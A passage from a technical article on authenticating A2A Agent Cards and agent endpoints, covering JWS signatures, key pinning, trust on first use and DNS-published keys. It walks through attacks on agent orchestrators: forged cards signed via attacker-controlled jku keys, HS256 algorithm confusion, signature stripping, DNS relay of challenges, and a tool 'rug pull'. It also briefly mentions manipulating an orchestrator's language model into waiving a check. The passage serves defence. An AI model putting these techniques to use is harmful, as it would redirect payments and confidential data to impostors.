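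3. It puts the rest in canonical form under RFC 8785, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, which fixes the field order, the spacing and the way of writing numbers and text. The payment card then begins with {"capabilities":{"streaming":false},"defaultInputModes": and ends with "version":"1.0.0"}.
4. It writes a short protected header about the key.
5. It encodes the header and the card in base64url, a way of writing any bytes as letters, digits, hyphens and underscores. It joins the two with a full stop and signs the result.
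6. It adds the encoded header and the signature to the card's signatures list.

The format is JSON Web Signature (JWS), defined in RFC 7515. Norden Freight's protected header might be:

```json
{
  "alg": "ES256",
  "kid": "norden-2026",
  "jku": "https://nordenfreight.example/keys.json",
  "typ": "JOSE"
}
```

The alg field names the signing algorithm, and kid is a label for the key. The optional jku field gives the address of a key set, a JSON file of public keys. If *H* is the header and *C* is the canonical card, the publisher computes

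*m* = base64url(*H*) + "." + base64url(*C*)
*s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*).

Since *m* includes the header, changing the jku in an existing signature invalidates that signature. But anyone can replace the whole signature with a new one, because step 2 left the signatures field out of *C*.

To verify the card, a client reads the header, obtains a public key *pk*, repeats steps 1 to 3 on the card it received, rebuilds *m* and runs Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*). Under the specification, clients obtain the key using the kid and jku, "or from a trusted key store". These two options are listed in the same step, although they give very different protection.

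### A forged card with a valid signature

Suppose the attacker owns norden-freight.example and has copied the payment card, changing only the endpoint. The attacker generates a new key pair, publishes the public key at https://norden-freight.example/keys.json under the label "norden-2026", and signs the forged card. The signature's header differs from Norden Freight's by one hyphen in the jku.

A client that follows the jku downloads the attacker's public key and uses it to check the attacker's signature. Verification succeeds for any card the attacker signs, because the card, the signature and the key all come from the attacker.

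*JSON Web Signature (JWS)* (Jones, 2015) requires clients to download a key set over TLS and validate the server's identity. This prevents a third party from swapping the keys in transit. It doesn't stop the attacker here, whose server is at norden-freight.example and has a certificate for that name.

Any system that uses JWS can have this problem. A Stack Exchange user asked what prevents an attacker from replacing the header fields and signing altered content with a new key. Someone replied that the verifier is responsible for checking whether it can trust the key.

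### The same card and a key the client already holds

Now suppose the shop's administrator copied Norden Freight's public key, *pk*ₙ, from a signed contract into the client's settings. Call the attacker's public key *pk*ₐ.

| Step | Client follows the jku | Client uses the stored key |
|---|---|---|
| Read the header | kid "norden-2026", jku on the hyphenated domain | The same, but the client ignores the jku |
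| Obtain the key | *pk*ₐ, from the attacker's key set | *pk*ₙ, from the client's settings |
| Rebuild *m* from the forged card | No error | No error |
| Run Verify | Succeeds | Fails |

The forgery fails at the last step because the attacker would need Norden Freight's private key to produce a signature that verifies under *pk*ₙ. Reusing the "norden-2026" label doesn't give the attacker that key. Copying Norden Freight's signature onto the forged card also fails, because the endpoint is part of *m* and the signature covers the old endpoint.

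The attacker also gains nothing by serving the genuine card unchanged from the hyphenated domain, since the task still goes to Norden Freight. An old card is more dangerous because the header fields listed in the specification do not include an expiry date. A card that Norden Freight signed two years ago therefore still verifies as long as the client accepts the key. If the company has since let the domain in that card lapse, an attacker can register it and serve the old card.

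The stored key also reveals changes made by an intruder on Norden Freight's web host, unless the intruder can use the private key too. AG2's server software, for instance, signs a card again whenever the operator's code modifies it for a particular request, so the server needs access to the key while it runs. AG2 advises operators to load the key from a secret store or have a separate key-management service do the signing. A key-management service may prevent an intruder from copying the key, but an intruder who controls the server process could probably still request a signature on a forged card. Signing each new version of the card on another machine avoids this.

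Ghumare warns, "Signing fixes card integrity. It does not fix identity." For a client that follows the jku, the warning is accurate and may even overstate what signing does, since the attacker in the example changed the card without the client noticing. For a client that got the key from Norden Freight's contract, a valid signature does show that the holder of Norden Freight's key approved that endpoint, but not whether the company should get the work.

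### Key lookup in the official Python library

Sokolaj (2025) added card signing to A2A's official Python library in December 2025, in a series of patches titled *fix*. To verify cards, a developer chooses where keys come from by passing in a function, `key_provider`, which takes the `kid` and `jku` from a signature and returns a key. The library then canonicalizes the card and checks the signature.

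Both of these functions are valid key providers:

```python
def key_from_card(kid, jku):
    return download_key_set(jku)[kid]

def key_from_settings(kid, jku):
    return NORDEN_PUBLIC_KEY
```

A client with the first function accepts the forged payment card, and replacing that function with the second is enough to make the client reject it. AG2's example uses the second kind, a one-line function that ignores both arguments and returns a fixed key. Ghumare's example passes in a function named jwks_lookup without showing its contents, and the accompanying text describes a production verifier as one that fetches the key from the jku key set. A developer who follows that description literally, without also checking the address, ends up with the first function.

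A client with many suppliers needs more than a fixed key, and the library's design makes it easy to accept a card signed by the wrong supplier. Suppose a developer keeps the keys of Norden Freight and 20 other carriers in one store and looks them up by kid. One of the other carriers could publish a card that names Norden Freight as the provider, sign it with its own key and use its own kid. The lookup function would find that carrier's key, and verification would succeed. The function can't prevent this because it receives neither the card nor the name of the company the client wanted. The verifier also returns nothing on success, so the caller doesn't learn which key matched. The developer can avoid this problem by building a separate verifier for each supplier, with only that supplier's keys.

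Common Agent Runtime's *car-a2a 0.6.0*, a third-party Rust implementation, makes both errors less likely. Its verification function takes one key from the caller, never follows a jku, and returns the position of the signature that matched.

The Python library also requires a list of permitted algorithms. The first draft had no such list; sokoliva (2025) added it in *feat*, the pull request for the signing code, after an automated reviewer pointed out the danger of algorithm confusion. ES256 uses a key pair, but HS256, another JWS algorithm, uses one shared secret both to sign and to verify. If the verifier uses whatever algorithm the card names, an attacker can write HS256 in the header and sign the card with the bytes of Norden Freight's public key as the secret. A careless verifier will then check the signature with the same bytes and accept it. AG2 tells developers never to widen the list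 to whatever the card names. The Rust implementation takes the algorithm from the card's header and has no such list, so its protection against this attack depends on how the underlying cryptographic library handles different key types.

### Rules for following a key address

If clients store keys directly, every client must be updated when a supplier changes its key. A client can instead fetch keys from the jku address, subject to rules that the card's publisher did not write. Section 8.4 of the A2A specification has no rule about which addresses are acceptable. It recommends HTTPS for fetching keys, allows clients to keep a trusted key store and forbids the use of expired or revoked keys.

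Lin (2026), in *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, advises against blindly following a key address from an untrusted card and says operators should have an approved policy for finding keys. Lin also recommends limiting network access during verification. A client that downloads from any address in the jku lets a stranger choose which address it contacts, possibly one inside the client's company network that outsiders cannot reach.

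The simplest such policy is a list of allowed hosts that the client's administrator maintains. Before downloading anything, the client looks up the jku's host in the list and rejects the card if the host is absent. The comparison has to cover the whole host name, for the same reason as an address rule in a schema. The client should refuse redirects to other hosts. The list should not include any host where the public can upload files, because an attacker could upload a key set there.

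With a single list for all suppliers, any listed company can sign a card in another's name, as with a single key store. The list should therefore record which host belongs to which supplier.

Trusted Shops' *ADR-009*, a design record for a trust protocol, compares three kinds of entry for such a list:

| Entry | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Domain only, with a standard path for the key set | The administrator records only a domain | An attacker who hijacks the domain's DNS can substitute the keys |
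| Domain and exact key-set address | The owner can change keys without a list update, and can keep them on separate infrastructure | The list does not fix the keys themselves |
| Domain, address and key fingerprints | Strongest fixed defence | Every key change requires an update to every agent's list |

Trusted Shops chose the middle option. All three options work equally well against the lookalike domain, because norden-freight.example is not on the list. They differ when an attacker takes over part of the real company's infrastructure.

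Requiring the jku and the endpoint to share a host cannot replace a list, because it fails in the same way as the rule about the provider's website. It would also reject the specification's sample card, whose jku is on example.com and whose endpoints are on georoute-agent.example.com.

Some designs make the expected signer explicit. IETF's *Signature-Keys* (2026), a draft about supplying keys for signed web requests, includes a scheme in which the key set's address is the signer's identity. A client configured with https://nordenfreight.example/keys.json can detect that a forger's address is different. With Securesign's *sigstore a2a*, a tool for signing Agent Cards, the verifying program specifies in advance which account must have signed the card and which login service must have authenticated that account. Red Hat attaches a chain of certificates to the signature, so the client relies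 on a certificate authority it already accepts. In each case the client must still have the right address, account or authority before it reads the card.

### Removing the signature

An attacker who can't produce a valid signature can try an unsigned card. Since the A2A specification makes signing optional and only recommends verification, many developers will probably check signatures when they are present and accept unsigned cards otherwise. If a client works this way, the owner of the hyphenated domain can delete the signatures field from the forged card, and the client will accept it without using the stored key.

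The outcome depends on both choices:

| | Client accepts unsigned cards | Client requires a signature |
|---|---|---|
| Client takes the key from the card's jku | Forgery accepted | Forgery accepted, signed with the attacker's key |
| Client uses a stored key | Forgery accepted, with no signature | Forgery rejected |

In the Python library, a verifier raises an error if a card has no signatures. But the verifier is an optional argument that defaults to None, so a client that never sets one accepts every card. Verification is also optional in a draft of the official JavaScript library's signing feature (guglielmo-san, *feat*), where the developer can pass in a verification function when fetching a card.

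AG2 requires signatures once a developer sets a verifier, and its documentation gives the removal attack as the reason. The client then cannot connect to an honest agent that does not sign its card. A company that uses both suppliers that sign and suppliers that do not therefore has to record which ones sign, using a source other than the cards.

Cards that a client obtains another way need the same check. The December 2025 patches to the Python library run the verifier when the client downloads a card, but the library's connect function accepts a card object from the developer's own code without verifying it. AG2 also verifies cards from a registry or disk cache, and the extended card that some agents send after login.

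Automated card checkers give little help here. Lumar's checker reports a malformed signatures field but accepts unsigned cards. It does warn if a card's declared signing key is one of the sample keys that Internet standards publish for developers to test with. The private halves of those keys are published too, so anyone could forge that agent's signature.

### When honest signatures fail

Verification also fails if the signer and verifier produce different canonical forms of the same card. Sorting fields and removing spaces rarely causes a mismatch, but removing default values does, because RFC 8785 has no rule for it and each A2A implementation has to write that step itself.

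The official Python library got it wrong at first. The specification illustrates the step with a fragment of a card that has an empty description, an empty list of skills, and two capabilities set to false. Applying each version of the rules to that fragment gives three different results:

| Rules | Canonical form |
|---|---|
| Specification | {"capabilities":{"pushNotifications":false,"streaming":false},"description":"","name":"Example Agent","skills":[]} |
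| Library, December 2025 | {"name":"Example Agent"} |
| Library, February 2026 | {"capabilities":{"pushNotifications":false,"streaming":false},"name":"Example Agent"} |

The December code deleted every empty or false value, whether or not the field was required. *fix(core): preserve legitimate falsy values in _clean_empty* (cchinchilla-dev, 2026) corrected the treatment of false and zero in release 0.3.24. It still removed empty text and empty lists from required fields, though few real cards have an empty description or no skills. The correction also created a new mismatch for cards with false settings, which are common. If a publisher signed a card containing "streaming": false with an earlier release, a client on 0.3.24 computes different bytes and rejects the card.

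Accented letters are also likely to cause failures. The December code calls Python's standard JSON writer with its default settings, which turn "ü" into the six characters \u00fc. RFC 8785 keeps the letter as it is. If a company called Müller signed its card with that code, the card would fail verification in any client that follows the RFC.

Deleting too much also leaves part of the card unprotected. The December code omits a login requirement from the signed bytes if its list of permissions is empty, as in {"apiKey": []}. Someone who passes the card on could delete that requirement without invalidating the signature. The harm is small here because the genuine server should refuse a request without the key.

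Common Agent Runtime's signing code has no separate step for default values. According to a comment in the code, any verifier using RFC 8785 can reproduce the same bytes, but that is true only if the signer and verifier start from the same set of fields.

Intermediaries can break signatures too. Lin reports that version 0.10.0 of the AISIX gateway, a product of Lin's company, replaces the endpoint addresses in a card with the gateway's but leaves the old signatures in place. Clients then reject the card, which is correct because an attacker would make the same kind of change. Lin recommends keeping signed cards away from that part of the gateway. An operator who needs the new addresses could have the gateway sign the modified card with its own key, which clients would have to obtain separately.

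These faults are hard to tell from attacks. According to AG2's documentation, an altered card, an unknown key and a forbidden algorithm all produce the same message, "No valid signature found". A difference in canonical form would produce it too. AG2 treats every such failure as a reason to stop, and its documentation suggests narrowing the key function and the algorithm list one at a time to find the cause. If neither is at fault, the two operators can compare the canonical bytes their programs produce for the same card.

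## Pinned keys and identifiers that contain a key

The key the shop's administrator copied from Norden Freight's contract is a simple pin. A full pin record also holds the supplier's name, the addresses the supplier may use, and the source of the key.

### The pin record and the check

A record for the payment agent could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "Norden Freight Payments",
  "key_fingerprint": "sha256:5d41c0...e97b",
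  "endpoints": ["https://pay.nordenfreight.example/a2a"],
  "source": "supply contract, appendix B",
  "date": "2026-11-02"
}
```

The fingerprint here identifies the public key that the payment server uses for HTTPS. The automatic check doesn't use the source or date. They help an administrator who finds the record later decide how far to trust it.

Write *f* for the stored fingerprint, *E* for the list of permitted endpoints and *H* for the hash function. For each task, the orchestrator's software does the following:

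1. It takes the supplier's name from the user's request or the shop's own supplier list, and finds the record with that name.
2. It reads the endpoint *u* from the Agent Card and stops unless *u* is in *E*.
3. It connects to *u* and runs the ordinary HTTPS check, during which the server proves that it holds the private key matching its public key *pk*.
4. It computes *H*(*pk*) and stops unless the result equals *f*.
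5. It sends the task over that connection.

The forged card from norden-freight.example fails at step 2. An intruder in the real company's DNS can pass steps 2 and 3 but fails at step 4, because the intruder's certificate contains a different key.

The name in step 1 can't come from the card. An attacker could call an agent "Norden Freight Invoices", and software that searched for that name would find no record and treat the agent as a new supplier. If the server redirects the client to another address, the client has to start again from step 2.

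On a mismatch, the calling program has to end the call before sending any of the task, because the task contains the invoice and the bank card details. A program that logs the mismatch and carries on gives the attacker the same data as a program with no pin. Falling back on the ordinary certificate check is no better, because the DNS intruder passes it. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) similarly recommends that agent systems "fail closed" when they can't validate another party's credentials.

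Ordinary code, not the orchestrator's language model, should make the comparison. If the model could waive a mismatch, an attacker would try to manipulate it into doing so. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a proposed identity system for agents from different organisations, keeps its security checks outside the model so that they don't depend on the model's behaviour.

### Choosing what to pin

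The client can pin other things besides the server's key. Each choice stops different attacks, and each breaks after a different harmless change:

| Pinned item | Stops | Does not stop | Harmless change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server certificate | Any other server, even one with a valid certificate for the domain | An intruder on the genuine server | Every certificate renewal |
| Server's public key | The same | The same | A renewal that creates a new key |
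| Card-signing key | Forged or altered cards from any source | A DNS intruder who leaves the card alone | A new signing key |
| Endpoint URL | Cards that list another address | A DNS intruder | A move to a new address |
| Hash of the whole card | Any edit to the card | A DNS intruder who leaves the card alone | Any edit, such as a new skill |

Pinning the certificate has little advantage over pinning the public key inside it. Both identify the same private key, and the key can stay the same when the certificate is renewed. But many renewal tools create a new key each time by default, so the supplier has to turn that off or warn its customers.

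A pinned card-signing key and a pinned server key protect against different attacks. Suppose an intruder in Norden Freight's DNS serves the genuine signed card but sends traffic for pay.nordenfreight.example to another machine. The card's signature is valid and the address is correct, so a client that pins only the signing key sends the task to the intruder. Suppose instead that an intruder on the company's web host leaves the endpoint alone but changes the login service's address in the card. A client that pins only the payment server's key may then send its login details to the intruder's page before it contacts the payment server. It makes sense to pin both keys for an agent that handles money.

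Pinning the server key is less useful if Norden Freight's agent runs on a hosting platform that uses one certificate for many customers, because the pin then identifies the platform rather than Norden Freight.

Pinning the endpoint URL is the easiest to set up, because the administrator only needs the address. It stops the lookalike domain, but it relies on DNS and on the company renewing its domain. Pinning a hash of the whole card is the strictest option for the card's contents, but it is probably too strict for most suppliers, because even a corrected spelling mistake would stop all calls until somebody approved the new version.

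### Fixing the content as well as the publisher

A client that pins a signing key accepts anything the key's owner signs, including a card very different from the one an administrator approved. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) addresses this problem for the tools that models use through MCP. The paper describes a "rug pull" in which a user approves a tool called "Daily Wallpaper", which fetches a picture and sets it as the desktop background. Weeks later, the provider changes the server so that the tool also searches the user's documents for financial files and uploads them. The client never asks for approval again because the tool's name and version number stay the same.

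Under ETDI, the provider signs a definition containing the tool's description, input and output formats, version number and permissions. The client stores the version, permissions and a hash of the definition once the user approves them. When it next receives a definition for that tool, it responds as follows:

| What the client receives | What it does |
|---|---|
| A definition with an invalid signature | Rejects the tool |
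| The approved version with the same hash | Accepts it |
| The approved version with a different hash | Logs possible tampering and asks the user again |
| A newer version | Asks the user again |
| An older version | Logs a warning, and the implementer decides what follows |

The signature shows who published the definition, and the hash detects any change since the last approval. An orchestrator could treat Agent Cards the same way, accepting a new card automatically only if the signing key and the hash both matched, and otherwise holding it for an administrator.

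The published pseudocode does not safely handle the case in the last row of the table. The branch for older versions contains only a log message and a comment, so the program goes on to store the older definition as the approved one. If a developer copied the code without adding a rule for this case, an attacker could bring back an old signed definition with a known flaw, and the client would overwrite its record of the newer one.

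ETDI also can't detect every rug pull, because the hash covers the tool's definition and not its code. Bhatt and colleagues suggest adding a hash of the API contract, a formal description of the requests and responses the server handles. That would expose changes to the contract, but a provider can change what the code does while leaving the contract the same, and the wallpaper tool's provider would have good reason to. The declared permissions help here only if the user's software enforces them.

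The OpenID Foundation group warns that people who see too many approval requests start to approve them by reflex. ETDI also needs the provider's public key in advance. Bhatt and colleagues suggest shipping keys with the client application, or getting them from a registry or a certificate authority.

The security analysis of ETDI consists of reasoned argument and sample code, with no attack trials. In the forum thread *What does agent security actually need from a framework?*, a developer replying to Rain_AMS described ETDI as "mostly paper plus reference implementation, but the right shape".

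### Getting the key in advance

The safest time to fill a pin record is before the first call to the endpoint. The supplier can print the fingerprint in a contract, or an administrator can phone the supplier and ask someone to read it out. The administrator must use a telephone number already on file, not one from the Agent Card. In *The Secure Shell (SSH) Protocol Architecture*, Ylonen and Lonvick (2006) suggest using the telephone to check keys in SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to remote machines.

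Whoever compares the fingerprints has to check every character, because an attacker can generate key pairs until one has a fingerprint that starts the same way. Matching the first *b* bits takes about 2^*b* attempts. The first eight hexadecimal characters contain 32 bits, so matching them takes about 4.3 billion attempts, which an ordinary computer can make within a day. Matching all 256 bits is infeasible.

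Some agent software can store such keys. The *A2A Quickstart* for JACS, a tool for signing agents' documents, lists three trust policies: open, verified and strict. The open policy allows agents that don't use JACS, and the verified policy rejects them. The strict policy also requires the signer to be in the client's local trust store. A check can therefore report that a signature is valid and still reject the agent, and the troubleshooting guide has an entry on this.

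The guide's remedy is to add the agent to the trust store with a command that takes the agent's card as input. That is safe if the administrator has checked the card's key against a contract. If the administrator simply passes in the card the client just downloaded, the strict policy will accept whoever published it.

### Trust on first use

A client can also fill the record itself by accepting and storing the key it sees at first contact, then requiring the same key afterwards. This is called trust on first use, and SSH made it familiar. Ylonen and Lonvick write that a client can know a server's key either by keeping a local list of names and keys or by trusting a certification authority that vouches for each pairing. The local list needs no central organisation but "may become burdensome to maintain".

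SSH also lets a client skip the check the first time it connects to a server. The connection is then safe from someone who only listens, but not from someone who intercepts it and answers in the server's place. Ylonen and Lonvick advise against allowing such connections by default. They kept the option because no system for distributing keys was widely deployed, and a secure protocol gives no protection if people find it too inconvenient to use.

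In today's SSH software the user chooses how strict to be. Linux Audit's *SSH StrictHostKeyChecking option* lists four settings:

| Setting | Unknown key | Changed key |
|---|---|---|
| yes | Does not save it automatically | Refuses to connect |
| ask (the default) | Asks the user | Refuses to connect |
| accept-new | Saves it automatically | Refuses to connect |
| no | Saves it automatically | Connects |

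An orchestrator usually has no user to ask, so its realistic choices are "yes", with keys delivered in advance, and "accept-new". The "no" setting gives up most of the benefit of a pin. A client can still limit the damage without refusing the connection. According to IBM's *Host key checking*, ssh warns the user and disables password login when a key has changed, so that an impostor can't collect the password. An orchestrator has less room for this kind of compromise, because the task it sends is often sensitive itself.

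Keys often change for harmless reasons, such as a reinstallation of the remote machine. Oracle's *Working With known_hosts* reproduces the warning that SSH users see, which includes the line "someone could be eavesdropping on you right now" and then a note that the key may simply have changed. A person who sees the warning can telephone the machine's administrator. An unattended orchestrator should stop and leave the question for a person, so some honest suppliers will be unreachable for a while. Breakage of this kind was one reason web browsers dropped key pinning.

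Two histories of the payment agent show what trust on first use protects:

| | Genuine agent found first | Impostor found first |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, first call | Stores Norden Freight's key and sends the task | Stores the attacker's key and sends the task |
| Tuesday, the impostor answers | Refuses | Sends the task |
| Wednesday, the genuine agent answers | Sends the task | Refuses |

In the right-hand column, the orchestrator gives the attacker a set of bank card details on Monday. The refusal on Wednesday is the first sign of trouble, and it looks like a fault at Norden Freight.

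The size of the benefit depends on how often the orchestrator returns to the same agent. Suppose that each search for Norden Freight leads to the same impostor with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that the orchestrator sends *n* tasks. Without a pin, the impostor receives *np* tasks on average. With trust on first use, the impostor receives the first task with probability *p*. It receives a later task only if both the first search and the current one led to it, which has probability *p*². The average is

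*p* + (*n* − 1)*p*².

For *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, that is about 0.02 tasks instead of 1. For *n* = 1, the two averages are the same, so the pin doesn't help.

Real searches are rarely independent. A false registry entry can mislead all of them, and an orchestrator that saves the first address will reuse it. In either case, one bad first contact sends all *n* tasks to the impostor, so the average number of misdirected tasks is *np* again.

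On first contact with an agent, an orchestrator has no earlier key to compare. If it makes 1,000 calls to five regular partners, this affects five calls, but if it spreads them over 800 agents, it affects 800, or four-fifths of the total. An agent that searches during a task, as in the IETF draft, adds the results to the set it works with from then on. Trust on first use would protect the later steps only if the first result was genuine.

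SSH also stores each server's key under the name the user typed, so at least the name comes from someone who knows which machine they want. Orchestrators often lack this advantage. One that searches for "freight payment" gets both the name and the key from the same unknown party.

*Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (2026) describes the Pilot Protocol, a network for AI agents where each agent creates a key pair when it registers and is private by default. Two agents must complete a handshake, which the network's registry relays, before they can exchange anything else. The handshake shows that the holders of two keys have agreed to talk, but an orchestrator still has to find out which company holds the other key.

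### Names that contain the key

Instead of storing a key beside a name, a system can make the key part of the name. Public keys for Ed25519, a common signature algorithm, are only 32 bytes long, which is short enough. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, uses this idea in the Agent Identity Protocol, a design for identifying agents and recording who has delegated work to whom. It has two kinds of identifier:

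- aip:web:nordenfreight.example/payments refers to a document on the company's web server, which lists the agent's current keys.
- aip:key:ed25519:z6Mkf... contains the agent's public key, written in letters and digits.

With an aip:key identifier, the verifier reads the key from the identifier itself and needs no lookup. An impostor with a different key must therefore have a different identifier. The did:key format works the same way. It is one of a family of identifiers called DIDs, which the web standards body W3C defines. Many other kinds of DID require a lookup, often on a blockchain.

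The two kinds of AIP identifier offer different protection when an attacker takes over the company's domain. Each AIP identity document is signed with the agent's own key, and Prakash argues that a forged document will fail the signature check unless the attacker has the private key. This is true for a client that already knows the right key, but a client that meets an aip:web identifier for the first time takes the key from the document. An attacker can therefore fool it in the same way as a client that follows a card's jku. An aip:key identifier doesn't have this weakness, because the identifier itself determines which key must verify the signature.

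Checking a signature against a known key is easier than establishing whose key it is. In Prakash's tests, AIP rejected all 100 tokens signed with the wrong key, as did a system using ordinary signed tokens without AIP's additions. But the shop manager asked for "Norden Freight", and nothing in z6Mkf... shows that it belongs to that company. AIP lets an agent advertise its identifier in its Agent Card, but a client that gets the identifier there gets whatever the card's publisher wrote. Prakash makes the same point about DIDs, which a verifier still needs an outside reason to trust.

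How far the client can trust the key therefore depends on where it got the identifier. If the identifier is in a signed contract, it works as a pin delivered in advance. If it came from a search result, the client is trusting the key on first use. A trusted partner can also supply the identifier. Suppose Norden Freight subcontracts a delivery and sends the shop a signed message containing the subcontractor's identifier. The shop can then recognise the subcontractor's key at first contact, if it trusts Norden Freight to choose subcontractors well.

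These names work best where the orchestrator creates the other agent itself, which is the use Prakash has in mind. An orchestrator that starts a helper for a few minutes can generate the helper's key pair, so it doesn't have to get the name from another source. AIP has no way to change the key behind an aip:key identifier, which is a serious limitation for a payment agent that should last for years but not for a helper whose name expires with the job. AIP's first version also omits a procedure for two agents to authenticate each other with these identifiers, so an orchestrator checking a server this way would have to add its own proof of possession.

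An identifier can also contain a hash of a document. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, define an Agent Identity Document, which lists an agent's language model and tools along with the method for verifying the output of each. The agent's identifier is

*ID* = Hash(serialize(*AID*)),

where *AID* is the document and serialize writes it as a fixed string of bytes. Anyone who has the identifier can download the document from an untrusted source, hash it and see whether it is the right one. Their example is a trading agent that uses a particular version of GPT-4o and a feed of cryptocurrency prices. Upgrading the model would give it a new identifier.

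VET is meant to show that a given configuration produced a given output, even if the company hosting the agent is dishonest. Its identifiers therefore specify the configuration but not who runs it. Anyone with access to the same model and tools could run the trading agent's configuration and produce valid proofs under the same identifier. If Norden Freight's payment agent had only a VET identifier, an attacker could host an exact copy and collect the bank card details customers sent. Customers would also need to pin the company's key.

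### The objection about scale

The OpenID Foundation group told NIST in March 2026 that agents often have no identifier that works everywhere and no standard way to publish signed information about themselves. It argued that companies therefore fall back on "manual allowlists and out-of-band key exchange", which prevent reliable verification between organisations and leave poor audit trails. In one of its examples, a personal assistant contacts a shop's agent, which then contacts a delivery company's agent. The user is unlikely to have exchanged keys with the delivery company.

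The arithmetic supports the objection. If each of *n* organisations pins a key for every other, they need *n*(*n* − 1) records in total, which is 90 for 10 organisations and 999,000 for 1,000.

The group instead recommends federation, such as OpenID Federation, one of the Foundation's own standards. Each participant stores the keys of a few trust anchors, which vouch, directly or through intermediaries, for everyone else's keys. Ylonen and Lonvick described the same trade-off for SSH twenty years earlier. With a central authority, each client ideally stores only one key but depends heavily on that authority. A federation still begins with a pin, because each client has to be given the authority's key by a reliable route.

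Many companies may never face the worst case in the arithmetic. A shop that uses five carriers needs five records, however many carriers exist. It already signs a contract with each one and checks its bank details, so adding a key fingerprint to the paperwork takes little extra work. The A2A Project guide to discovery recommends direct configuration for "known, static relationships", but warns that a change to the remote agent's card may mean reconfiguring the client. Pins with a source and a date also partly address the complaint about audit trails, since they record who approved which key and on what basis.

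It is unclear how common such small, fixed groups are, because most would be on private networks, which public scans miss. A company can also pin only the few agents that handle payments or confidential data, and use a federation or registry to find agents for price quotes. The orchestrator's software must then keep payment tasks from going to an unpinned agent, even if the language model picks it.

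## Keys published in DNS and proved by the endpoint

Exchanging keys by contract takes a lot of work once a company has many partners. The company can instead publish its public key in DNS, where any client that knows the company's domain can look it up. The client then challenges the server to prove that it holds the matching private key.

Agent Identity and Discovery (AID) is an open specification that works this way. The current version of Agent Community's *Agent Identity & Discovery (AID)* (2026) is 2.1.1, dated October 2, 2026.

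### The record

The domain's owner publishes one TXT record, a line of free text in DNS, at the name _agent in front of the domain. Agent Community's *PKA Endpoint Proof*, a guide for implementers, gives this example:

```
v=aid2;u=https://api.example.com/mcp;p=mcp;k=ebVWLo_mVPlAeLES6KmLp5AfhTrmlb7X4OORC60ElmQ
```

Here v is the version, u is the endpoint and p is the protocol to use there ("a2a" for an A2A agent). The optional k is an Ed25519 public key, 32 bytes written as 43 characters.

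The client looks up only the exact host, never its parent domain. For pay.nordenfreight.example, it reads only the record at _agent.pay.nordenfreight.example. This matters on hosting platforms that give each customer a subdomain, because the parent domain belongs to someone else. If the client finds two valid records of the same version, it must stop. If it took the first one to arrive, it would sometimes accept a record that an attacker had added.

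### The challenge

When the record contains a key, the client must check it before using the endpoint:

1. It decodes k and confirms that the result is 32 bytes long.
2. It puts k into the text {"crv":"Ed25519","kty":"OKP","x":"ebVWLo_…"}, with the full key in place of the dots, and hashes that text with SHA-256. For the example record, the resulting key fingerprint is WWpn_pfHui9YKR4CZtQsDGMu7_Gch2zYChfSvnxgtPk.
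3. It generates a nonce, a random value of at least 32 bytes that it will use only once.
4. It sends a request to u, asking for a signature that includes the nonce and the fingerprint.
5. The server signs a short text about the request and its own response, and returns the signature.
6. The client rebuilds that text and verifies the signature with k.

If the server wants the client to log in first, the signed text looks like this:

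```
"@method";req: GET
"@target-uri";req: https://api.example.com/mcp
"@authority";req: api.example.com
"@status": 401
"@signature-params": ("@method";req "@target-uri";req "@authority";req "@status");created=1796428800;expires=1796428860;keyid="WWpn_...gtPk";alg="ed25519";nonce="...";tag="aid-pka-v2"
```

The first four lines give the type of request, the target address, the host name (the "authority") and the server's status code. The code 401 means the client has not logged in. A signed 401 counts as valid proof, so the client can check the server before sending it a password or access token.

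Most of the remaining rules stop someone from passing off a signature made for another occasion or another server:

| Rule | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| The client follows no redirects | Whoever answers at u could redirect the challenge to a server that has the key, and then receive the task |
| The signature covers the target address and host | A server could forward the challenge to the key's owner and present the answer as its own |
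| The nonce matches exactly | An impostor could replay a signature recorded earlier |
| The signature expires within 300 seconds, and preferably 60 | A client whose random number generator repeated a nonce would accept an old signature indefinitely |
| No cache stores the response | A cache could answer for the server with an old response |

The last two rules are mainly precautions. A fresh nonce already defeats replay, and a client would reject a cached response because its nonce would be wrong. The caching rule prevents the client from reporting that mismatch as a security failure when the server is honest.

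None of these rules stops an impostor who answers at the genuine URL and relays the challenge. Suppose an intruder in Norden Freight's DNS changes only the IP address for pay.nordenfreight.example, obtains a certificate for that name and leaves the AID record alone. When a client sends a challenge, the intruder's machine forwards it to the real server, which is still running at its old IP address. The target URL, host name and nonce are all correct, so the real server signs them. The intruder passes the signature back, and the client sends the task to the intruder.

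The relay works because the signed text doesn't identify the encrypted connection that carried the challenge. A client that had also pinned the fingerprint of the server's HTTPS key would detect the mismatch, because the intruder's certificate contains a different key.

### Records that point to someone else's agent

The basic proof also leaves out the domain where the client found the record. Suppose Norden Freight publishes this record at _agent.nordenfreight.example:

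```
v=aid2;u=https://pay.nordenfreight.example/a2a;p=a2a;k=<Norden Freight's key>
```

The owner of bargain-freight.example, an unrelated business, copies the line into its own DNS. A client that looks up bargain-freight.example then contacts Norden Freight's server, which answers the challenge correctly, so the proof succeeds.

The copied record creates false evidence that the two companies are connected, though it doesn't let the other business steal anything directly, since the task goes to Norden Freight. A directory that marked domains as "verified" after a successful proof would mark bargain-freight.example. The domain's owner could later point the record to a different server and keep the mark until the directory checked again.

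AID's remedy is called domain binding. The client adds a header to its request, AID-Domain, containing the domain it looked up, and asks the server to sign that as well. The signed text then has one more line:

```
"aid-domain";req: nordenfreight.example
```

When the client rebuilds the text, it fills in this line with the domain it looked up, so a signature for another domain fails. If the header contains bargain-freight.example, Norden Freight's server must not sign it. The specification recommends refusing with status 403 and no signature. The client treats this as a failed proof and stops.

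A server that doesn't support domain binding ignores the header and signs the basic text. What happens next depends on the client's setting:

| Server | Client prefers binding (the default) | Client requires binding |
|---|---|---|
| Supports it and serves the domain | Accepts | Accepts |
| Supports it and does not serve the domain | Rejects | Rejects |
| Does not support it | Accepts, and records that the proof is unbound | Rejects |

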